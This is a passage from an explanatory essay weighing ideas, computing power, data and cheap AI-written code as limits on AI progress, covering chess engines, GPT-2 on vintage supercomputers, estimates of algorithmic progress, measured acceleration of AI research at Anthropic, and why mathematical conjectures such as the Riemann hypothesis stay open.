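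*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), by the same experimenter, matched Rebel 6, from a family of programs that had won a world championship in 1992, against the latest Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match couldn't show how much weaker it was. The paper also compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer one, while good desktop processors had become about eight times faster in that time. Faster hardware explains 30–50% of the improvement, depending on the rating list used, and better methods explain the rest. All the test games were fast, so the split may differ at tournament speed.

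Something similar holds for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. In a list of software speed-ups, Gwern, an independent researcher, describes a 2020 study in which new solvers on old computers narrowly beat old solvers on new computers.

One reason not to carry the ten years over to AGI is that a good method saves less as the machine gets slower. At the fast end of the chess ladder, halving the computing power lowers Stockfish's rating by 14 points, but at the slow end it lowers it by more than 300. A machine from 1976 would be much slower than the slowest one in the table.

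The other reason is how people made Stockfish so good. Its developers test each change by having versions of the program play thousands of fast games against each other. A good desktop processor of 2021 examined about 11,500 times as many positions per second as the 1995 Pentium, so eight hours of testing on the newer processor would have taken the Pentium more than ten years. The 1994 desktop could have run the finished program, but its owner could hardly have used it to develop the program.

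### What small transformers do on old machines

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. In *ATTN/11* (2026), a hobbyist, dbrll, described training one on a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer from the 1970s. The network has 1,216 weights and learns to reverse a row of eight digits, so that 4 7 4 9 6 3 6 5 becomes 5 6 3 6 9 4 7 4. An ordinary program does this in a few lines, but a network has to learn from examples that the last digit goes first, the one before it second and so on, whatever the digits are.

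The first version, written in Fortran, would have needed about 6.5 hours to train. Setting a separate learning rate by hand for each part of the network cut this to an estimated 2.5 hours. After dbrll rewrote the program in the machine's own instructions and replaced the slow arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic and lookup tables, the PDP-11 finished training in 5.5 minutes and reversed every test row correctly. The whole program fits in 19.2 kilobytes of memory.

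So a 1970s machine could have run a transformer, and the speed-up of about 70 times came entirely from programming. But dbrll worked out the arithmetic on a modern computer, with AI tools as assistants. The result also would not have impressed many people in 1976, because a beginner could have written a program to do the same thing in an afternoon.

Old machines can also run language models trained elsewhere. In December 2024 the company EXO Labs bought a Pentium II with 128 megabytes of memory for £118.88 and used it to generate stories. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* reports that a model with 260,000 weights generated 39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and one with 15 million generated about one. A model with a billion weights, small by current standards, would have taken nearly two minutes per token.

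The smallest of these models don't write well. A forum user, adwn, quoted a sentence from a model with about 300,000 weights: "I lost my broken broke in my cold rock." Another user answered that the grammar was plausible, and that people could have built narrow but useful applications like this decades earlier if they had been looking in the right direction. That may be true, but people already had ways to produce plausible grammar with less computation. When adunk posted *Soul Player C64*, a transformer with 25,000 weights for the Commodore 64 home computer, to a programmers' forum, one reader suspected that counting which words follow which would predict text better, and said that in their experience transformers work poorly when made small.

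Training takes far more computing than running, because a network does about three times as much arithmetic to learn from a token as to write one, and it has to learn from a great many. At the speed EXO Labs measured, the Pentium II would have needed about 90 years to train the 15-million-weight model on a billion tokens. The training text is an even bigger problem, because it would not have existed without large models. The story models learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write for training small models.

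### GPT-2 on a Cray-1

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, was one of the first language models to write coherent paragraphs. The blogger Dynomight compares four estimates of the arithmetic used to train it, which range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. The lowest assumes one pass through the training text, but GPT-2's training made several. One of the two highest is based on a model of the same size trained on fourteen times as much text. Dynomight settles on 10²¹, which is probably right to within a factor of three.

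The Cray-1, the famous supercomputer of 1976, could do at most 160 million operations a second. Dividing gives

10²¹ ÷ (1.6 × 10⁸ per second) ≈ 6 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 200,000 years.

In 1997 the fastest computer in the world, ASCI Red, did about 10¹² operations a second and would have needed 32 years. IBM's BlueGene/L, after an expansion in November 2005, could have finished in 41 days. These times assume the machines always ran at full speed, and in practice they might have taken two to four times as long.

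Modern methods reduce the number of operations needed. In January 2026 Karpathy used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train a model that slightly outperforms GPT-2, about 23 times fewer than GPT-2 took, according to the public *Leaderboard* of his nanochat project. Matching the smallest version of GPT-2, which had 124 million weights rather than the largest version's 1.5 billion, takes fewer still. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that participants in a public contest can now train a network to that level in 1.43 minutes on eight processors, which can do at most about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations in that time.

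| Machine | GPT-2 with 2019 methods | GPT-2 level with 2026 methods | Smallest GPT-2 with 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 (1976) | 200,000 years | 8,600 years | 140 years |
| ASCI Red (1997) | 32 years | 1.4 years | 8 days |
| BlueGene/L (2005) | 41 days | 43 hours | 42 minutes |

No known method would have been enough in 1976. A year on the Cray-1, then the most expensive computer in the world, comes to about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb (twenty tokens of text per weight), this would train a model of about six million weights. That model wouldn't fit, because the Cray-1's memory held only about a million numbers. Even with the best methods of 2026, one could have hoped for something between the two small story-writing models on the Pentium II. This contradicts McCarthy's view that the machines of the 1970s were fast enough, at least for any method found so far.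 It doesn't rule out some quite different method, which is what McCarthy was looking for.

Better methods may not close the rest of the gap, because many of them help only on big machines. Other researchers had estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for the same result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), removed important inventions from a modern network one at a time and surveyed the literature for others. For small training runs, they could account for savings of less than 100-fold. Much of the remaining savings appeared only as the runs grew.

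By 2005, BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory, could have trained GPT-2, but nobody tried. Dynomight's explanation is that nobody knew how to improve language models, what it would cost, how long it would take, or how good the models would become. Moon landings were easier to fund because engineers in 1961 understood the physics and could see that the goal was worth reaching.

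Dynomight also imagines that civilisation collapses and that our descendants, after recovering the technology of 2005, remember only one fact about language models, that 10²¹ operations and a huge amount of text are enough to make a useful one. Dynomight thinks they would build it sooner than we did, which seems right. They would still have to reinvent the network and the training tricks, but they would know that the effort could succeed. The missing idea in 2005 was partly a method and partly the knowledge that it would work at that size, which people normally get only by trying it.

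For the largest current models, hardware is again the main constraint. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* calculates that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $105 million in 2026 and $12 billion on the supercomputers of 2012. On ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1946, they would cost 70 million times the world's current annual economic output.

### Backpropagation from 1970 to 2012

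After a mistake, the obvious way to find out how to change a weight is to nudge it, run the network again and see whether the error shrinks. LeCun's digit reader had 9,760 weights, so each picture would have taken 9,761 runs. Backpropagation works backwards from the error instead. If a weight w affects a neuron's output h, which affects the network's output y, which determines the error E, then the effect of the weight on the error is

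∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w.

Each factor is how much one quantity changes when the next one changes slightly. All the weights that feed the same neuron share the first two factors, so the program computes those once and reuses them. A pass forward and a pass back take about as much computation as three ordinary runs and give the answer for every weight. Nudging would have taken over 3,000 times as much computation, so the Sun would have needed 27 years instead of three days. For this network, one idea sped up training about as much as the 33 years of hardware improvements between the Sun and Karpathy's laptop, and the speedup is greater for larger networks.

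The idea existed well before it attracted much attention. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the backward calculation in 1970 as a way to trace rounding errors, and did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos proposed related uses in a 1974 thesis and applied it to neural networks in 1982, a date also given in Ontario Tech University's course notes. By then, most researchers had lost interest in neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that a network with a single layer cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. According to Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)*, they also objected that computers were too weak for large networks.

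Answering the objection about "exclusive or" didn't require a better computer. Before the digit-reversing transformer, dbrll wrote a program that trains a two-layer network on this problem with backpropagation, for an IBM machine of 1965 and a PDP-11 of 1970. So between 1970 and 1986, the hardware and mathematics for a small but telling demonstration already existed. Somebody still had to connect a technique for analyzing rounding errors with an unfashionable kind of network, and then convince other people. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams did so in 1986, with networks whose inner layers learned useful features by themselves.

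Minsky and Papert's point about computing power held up much longer. In 1990, according to MIT FutureTech, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr still said that slow computers kept networks small. The breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and two students trained AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. It learned from 1.2 million pictures in five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator*. The team expected faster cards and more pictures alone to improve the results, and later networks did improve this way.

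Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. LeCun's Sun managed about 250,000 useful operations a second, judging by the size of the digit reader and the three days it took to train. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken some 60,000 years. Gundlach and colleagues report that by 2019 better methods had cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. With those methods, the Sun would still have needed about 1,400 years.

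It would also have had nothing to learn from. AlexNet was trained on pictures from ImageNet, a collection that appeared in 2009. ImageNet's makers found the photographs on the web and paid thousands of people to label them over the internet. Nobody could have done this in 1989 at a reasonable price.

### Finding the method without the machine

All these experiments start with a method that somebody found on fast machines, which makes the old machines look better than they were. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy's account of his 2026 model, lists ideas that worked and ideas that failed, and advises people to test their own on a small network that trains in about five minutes. Each trial would have taken two to four weeks on ASCI Red. A hundred trials, most of them failures, would have occupied the world's fastest computer for at least four years. Even then, some of the conclusions would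 have been wrong, since Karpathy found that settings tuned on small networks don't always suit larger ones.

MIT FutureTech goes further and argues that ideas and data both follow from hardware, because with more computing power researchers would have seen earlier which directions were promising, and the results would have attracted people and money. LeCun similarly wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced research on neural networks. This argument fits the years after 1986 well but backpropagation's first sixteen years poorly. It is also hard to test, because any idea that arrived late can be blamed on slow machines. The LSTM, the type of network behind the best language models until 2017, even arrived early, in 1997, when training a GPT-2 would still have taken decades.

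The scarcity of text is easier to measure. GPT-2 was trained on about 40 gigabytes from some eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. One of Dynomight's readers doubted that anyone could have collected as much in 2005, the year Reddit started. Better methods have hardly reduced the need for text, since Karpathy's 2026 model was trained on roughly the same amount. In the late 1980s, IBM trained a translation program called Candide on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were available digitally in English and French. MIT FutureTech calls this collection just large enough for a model that predicts each word from the few words before it.

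In 1976, people would have had to type in the 40 gigabytes of text by hand. At sixty words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, a typist enters about 36 million characters a year, so the job would have taken around 1,100 person-years, just over half of what Cyc eventually used. A government could have paid for that. The text would have filled about 126 of IBM's largest disk drives. But no computer of the time could have learned much from it, and nobody had a reason to think that one ever would.

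## How much recent progress came from ideas, computing and cheap code

Running a modern program on an old machine compares two dates. To follow the trend between them, researchers estimate algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for the same result. Suppose a certain test score took 100 units of computing in 2020 and 25 units in 2022. The cost fell fourfold in two years, so efficiency doubled each year. In general, if the cost falls from C₀ to C₁ in t years, efficiency grows each year by a factor of

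(C₀ ÷ C₁)^(1/t).

Suppose that the biggest training run of 2022 also used four times as much computing as the biggest run of 2020. To match it with 2020 methods, developers would have needed 4 × 4 = 16 times the computing of the 2020 run. Researchers call this product effective compute. In this example, better methods and more computing contributed equally to the increase.

Real models seldom differ in only one respect, so researchers fit a formula to many of them. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. Their formula relates a model's error to its size, the amount of text it learned from and its date, which serves as a proxy for what researchers had learned by then. They found that the computing needed to reach a given error halved about every eight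 months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Larger training runs still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

Their measure was pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this number leaves out whatever a model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities:

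| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, so a study of loss would show no progress between them, even though o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Better methods don't account for all of these gains, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power, and models that reason at length need more of it to answer each question.

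An estimate based on abilities has to combine tests of very different difficulty. To do this, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. They assumed that a model's score is f(a(C − D)), where f is the S-shaped function from the cat-detecting neuron. With a steepness of 1, a model of capability 2 scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. Another model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark must have a capability of 3, even if it never took the easier one. According to Epoch AI, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

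Ho and colleagues compare this trend with the computing that went into each model and estimate that the gain from better methods is about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 100 units of computing would take fewer than three units two years later. But Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

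Kaplan knows how much computing Anthropic's models used, while outsiders have to guess. He says algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time, and public estimates had typically been too high. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's most powerful models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

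A rough calculation supports Kaplan. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022 and 2023, so a model trained with 10²⁶ used five times as many. If methods improved sixfold a year for three years, they improved 216-fold in total. Effective compute would then have grown 5 × 216 = 1,080-fold, and methods would account for 77% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If methods improved only threefold a year, they would still account for two-thirds.

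Yet Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because the computing that trains the final model is separate from the computing researchers use to work out how to train it.

### Savings that grow with the machine

The simple calculation assumes that a method saves the same fraction of computing on small and large runs, but many methods don't. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues of the transformer with the LSTM, the network it replaced. At 10¹⁵ training operations, an LSTM needs about 6 times as much computing as a transformer to reach the same loss. At 10¹⁷ it needs 28 times as much, and by extrapolation about 91 times as much at the size that the transformer's inventors used in 2017.

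The credit can therefore be divided in more than one way. Suppose a laboratory moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ operations to a transformer trained with 10¹⁷. An LSTM would need 28 × 10¹⁷ operations to match the transformer, or 2,800 times the original run. How that factor is divided depends on which change the laboratory makes first, although the final model is the same. If it changes the network first, the new method accounts for a factor of 6 and the bigger run for the remaining 467. If it increases the computing first, the bigger run accounts for a factor of 100 and the new method for 28.

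The same thing happened with the rule for dividing computing between network size and training text. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra computing into larger networks. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that developers had been making their networks too large and giving them too little text. The corrected rule gave the twenty tokens per weight used in the Cray-1 calculation. It makes almost no difference at about 10²⁰ operations, but cuts the computing needed for the largest runs by a factor of ten or more.

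Gundlach and colleagues calculated that better methods together cut the computing needed to reach a given loss 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, given how much training runs actually grew. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the same methods would have cut it only 155-fold.

| Estimate | Fixed result | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
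| Gundlach and colleagues, runs as they grew | Loss | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, runs of 10¹⁸ operations | Loss | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.6 months |

The last row is higher partly because benchmark scores include gains from reinforcement learning. The two middle rows count the same inventions over the same years and differ only in how much computing power people had.

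The question about 1976 concerns the small end of this trend. For a year-long training run on the Cray-1, the transformer would have cut the computing needed by roughly a factor of ten compared with an LSTM, which had not been invented yet either. Someone who thought of the transformer then would have had a useful technique for very small networks, but no way to see how useful it would become at larger scales.

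Forethought also argues that a clumsy first attempt at a new method may hide a small advantage over the well-tuned old one. But if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly made one might need a hundred times less computing than an LSTM, and somebody would notice. More computing therefore makes ideas whose advantage grows with computing easier to recognise as well as more valuable. Sutton's bitter lesson describes the same pattern from the perspective of the researchers whose methods lost.

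Having less computing makes experiments harder to run, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes. It reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with so much less computing can copy methods that work, but however clever their researchers are, they will find it much harder to discover the next method that helps only on large runs.

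### How much of the gain was insight

Large algorithmic progress can come from few ideas. The figures of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that one idea, the transformer, accounts for most of the progress measured by loss. Its advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computing, so at 10¹⁸ operations it should be about 60-fold. Dividing the total gain of 155-fold by 60 leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else people invented in eight years.

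Nearly all of that remainder also comes from known techniques. Gundlach and colleagues credit a factor of two to the mixture of experts, a network with many parts that uses only a few of them for each token and so does less arithmetic. Multiplying the separate effects of the smaller refinements that distinguish a modern transformer from an early one gives an expected 3.5-fold saving. Together they saved only 1.3-fold, presumably because several of them fix the same weakness.

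*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a huge difference to the transformer. It assumes that practitioners had always kept other settings close to their best values, apart from a mistake about network size that they corrected in 2022. If this is right, insight was rare and decisive, and the smooth curve of progress mostly shows one insight becoming more useful as machines grew.

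A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists what developers of recent open models changed. They adopted Muon, a new rule for adjusting weights that by itself roughly halves the computing needed. They also had models rephrase factual and mathematical text so that training on it again would teach more, and they changed the learning rate in stages. The reply also compares families of models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model reads a description of an everyday scene and chooses a sensible continuation, and finds a gain of more than tenfold between older and newer recipes.

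Karpathy's 23-fold saving on GPT-2 gives some support to the reply. The old and new models were both transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the saving. Gundlach and colleagues compared networks that learned from the same text, so their figures leave out gains from better text. Karpathy used a newer and more carefully filtered collection. The disagreement shrinks once we distinguish better networks from better data, and Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may have come from better data.

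Most of that work is repetitive trial and error. Somebody writes a filter, trains a small model on the text that passes through it, checks the score and tries another filter. Filtering also doesn't always help in larger training runs. Forethought cites a study in which it helped small runs but hurt large ones, so with enough computing power it was best not to filter at all.

Anthropic describes its own research in similar terms. *When AI builds itself* calls the transformer and the mixture of experts "eureka" moments and says such ideas come years apart. In the years between, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This is a company's view of its own field, and it supports the article's argument that AI can take over much of the work, but it does fit the published measurements.

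Some discoveries, such as the corrected rule for network size, don't fit neatly under either insight or grind. The rule looks like an insight because it can be stated in one sentence and changed how laboratories trained their models. But DeepMind's researchers found it largely by grind, training hundreds of networks and plotting the results. Anyone with the same budget who suspected the old rule was wrong could have done the same.

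### What happened when code became cheap

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which allows an unusually direct test of whether a shortage of programmers' time was holding AI back. If it was, progress should have jumped when AI began writing most of the code.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

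How much this should speed up progress depends on how much of the work was coding. If coding takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k).

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers with several processors. With k = 8, progress would be eight times as fast if coding took all the time (s = 1), 1.8 times as fast if it took half, and 1.1 times as fast if it took a tenth.

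For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the index that Ho and colleagues devised. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, that version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

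METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

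The figure of 1.9 is far below eight. Taken at face value, it would mean in the simple model that coding had been a little more than half of the work. So code was a constraint on AI research in the 2020s, but not the only one, since making code much easier to produce did not speed up progress nearly as much.

The test has weaknesses, because other things changed while code was becoming easier to produce, and there is no otherwise identical company without AI to compare Anthropic with. Jumps can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability and found that the acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing for each answer. The first of these models appeared in September 2024, when Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code, so easier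 coding can't explain that acceleration. One of the four measures showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't targeted.

METR therefore had to separate AI's contribution from everything else. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. They guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports these estimates. If 80% is right, AI help alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

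Outsiders can't check that attribution. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be especially useful for separating ideas from labour. One reason to take the conclusion seriously anyway is that METR's staff had not expected it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes this and adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

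Evidence from individual programmers is mixed. A METR trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the data from it unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they might have had to work without AI. The developers who expected AI to help them most were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understates the benefit.

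### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling productivity. Effective compute grows through better methods and larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, better methods have to make up the whole difference. If methods used to contribute two units of growth a year and larger runs one, doubling the total from three to six requires five units from methods, 2.5 times as many as before. If the two had contributed equally, methods would have to improve three times as fast.

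Researchers also need computing to test their methods. In Cotra's simple model, progress on methods is proportional to L^0.5 × K^0.5, where L is labour and K is the computing available for experiments. If K stays fixed, making this progress three times as fast takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, Cotra estimates four to nine times. The true figure today may be nearer ten, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner and the remaining ones take more work.

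Cotra calculated, rather than measured, the tenfold increase in labour, using a model based on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour did increase tenfold and progress only doubled, that would be strong evidence that labour was not the main obstacle. But if labour had an exponent of 0.9 instead of 0.5, a 3.4-fold increase would be enough to double progress. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report being about 12 times as productive, which agrees with the model, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

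In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with the best available model as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if this were literally true, Anthropic should be equally happy with no AI if its employees did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought at the time that a gain this large was very unlikely. A researcher may well finish four times as many scripts and still wait just as long for the results of an experiment.

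In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects to METR's 80% on related grounds. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company also gives them more computing, because they have more experiments to run. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli's objection concerns *research* compute. Tadepalli assumes progress is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is labour and K is computing. If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies computing by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 0.55 × 80 = 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to computing.

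The calculation assumes that extra computing doesn't get more expensive as a company uses more, which is doubtful, since the company has to buy scarce chips or take them from customers. A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic may have bought the extra computing because AI had made it useful. If so, the acceleration would not have happened without AI, and METR's 80% may be a fair estimate of AI's effect. Tadepalli's 44% is an estimate of what the researchers would have achieved with AI but no extra machines. That estimate matters more for the code-only hypothesis, which assumes the machines are already there.

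One interviewed researcher's remark fits both accounts. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written commentary on Tadepalli's post, quotes the researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code."

### Writing the experiment and choosing it

AI's help with research is most obvious where somebody has already decided what to do. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small network and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the comparison between models and people is more informative than the figure of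 52.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a randomised trial with a similar task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adapts an existing model to new data, each using one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed only about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Here too the goal was fixed, and participants could time the program to see whether an idea had worked.

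Choosing what to try is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. But at 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

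Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

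The agents' success shows how cheap code can partly replace insight. If the field in the earlier example could test a hundred possible learning machines a year instead of ten, it would take about five years instead of fifty to find the one that works, even if no one got better at guessing. Barlark reports that the researchers METR interviewed described something like this, and one said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. But the method requires enough computing for every attempt and a score that shows whether it succeeded. It works well for making a program faster, but much less well for finding a new kind of network whose advantage appears only in a run costing a hundred million dollars.

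METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers reported signs that it soon might. Anthropic considers the possibility that more computing and data won't produce good research judgement, in which case further progress would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. The company thinks this unlikely, because every ability it can measure has kept improving. It also reports that employees with capable models now produce far more ideas than it can pursue, so somebody still has to decide which ones get computing time.

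## Why problems stay open for decades in mathematics and invention

In AI research, ideas, computing power, data and money grew together, so it is hard to tell which of them limited progress. Mathematics is a simpler case. A conjecture is a precise statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved. Everyone who works on it has the same goal, many of them are very able, and until recently most needed little more than pencil and paper. When a conjecture stayed open for a century, mathematicians usually concluded that an idea was missing. In 2026 AI settled enough of these problems for us to check whether they were right.

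At least one famous problem stayed open for decades mainly because mathematicians lacked the computing power to carry out a strategy they already had. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. By the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians had a strategy for proving that they are. They would show that every map contains at least one arrangement from a certain list, and that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. But the list ran to nearly two thousand arrangements, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them, finishing the proof in 1976.

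AI Impacts measured how long conjectures usually stay open in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The group took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, recorded when people had posed and resolved them, and estimated a half-life of about 100 years. On that pattern, the chance that a conjecture is still open after t years is

P(open after t years) = 2^(−t/100).

The chance that a conjecture is still open after fifty years is then 71%, close to the 70% chance we guessed earlier that fifty years of work on AGI would fail if ideas were missing. The chance of a solution in the next decade, here about 7%, doesn't depend on how long people have already waited, as in the earlier calculation for a single missing idea. The sample probably exaggerates the delays, because a conjecture proved within a month seldom gets a name or a place in an encyclopedia.

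### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight that nobody could schedule. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859, in his only publication on number theory, according to Derbyshire's *Prime Obsession* (2003). It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating that number is too high by only 38,263. The hypothesis implies that for primes below x, this error never grows much faster than √x, which for a trillion is a million. Mathematicians usually state it in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros determine the error. When plotted, the zeros that matter all have a horizontal coordinate between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this coordinate is always exactly 1/2.

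*The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) surveys 165 years of approaches to the problem, from classical analysis to geometry and physics. In 2024, Quanta Magazine's *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* reported that mathematicians still had no idea how to prove the hypothesis. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that he expected the solution to need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas nobody had linked before. In October he thought the problem was still beyond AI and might see further progress around 2050.

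*Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported in May that hardly anyone was working on the problem. Its reputation scared people off. A mathematician who spent five years on it and failed would probably have had little to show for the time, so it made sense to work on something nearby. For much of the 167 years the problem has been open, then, mathematicians were not searching directly for a proof, even with a million-dollar prize on offer.

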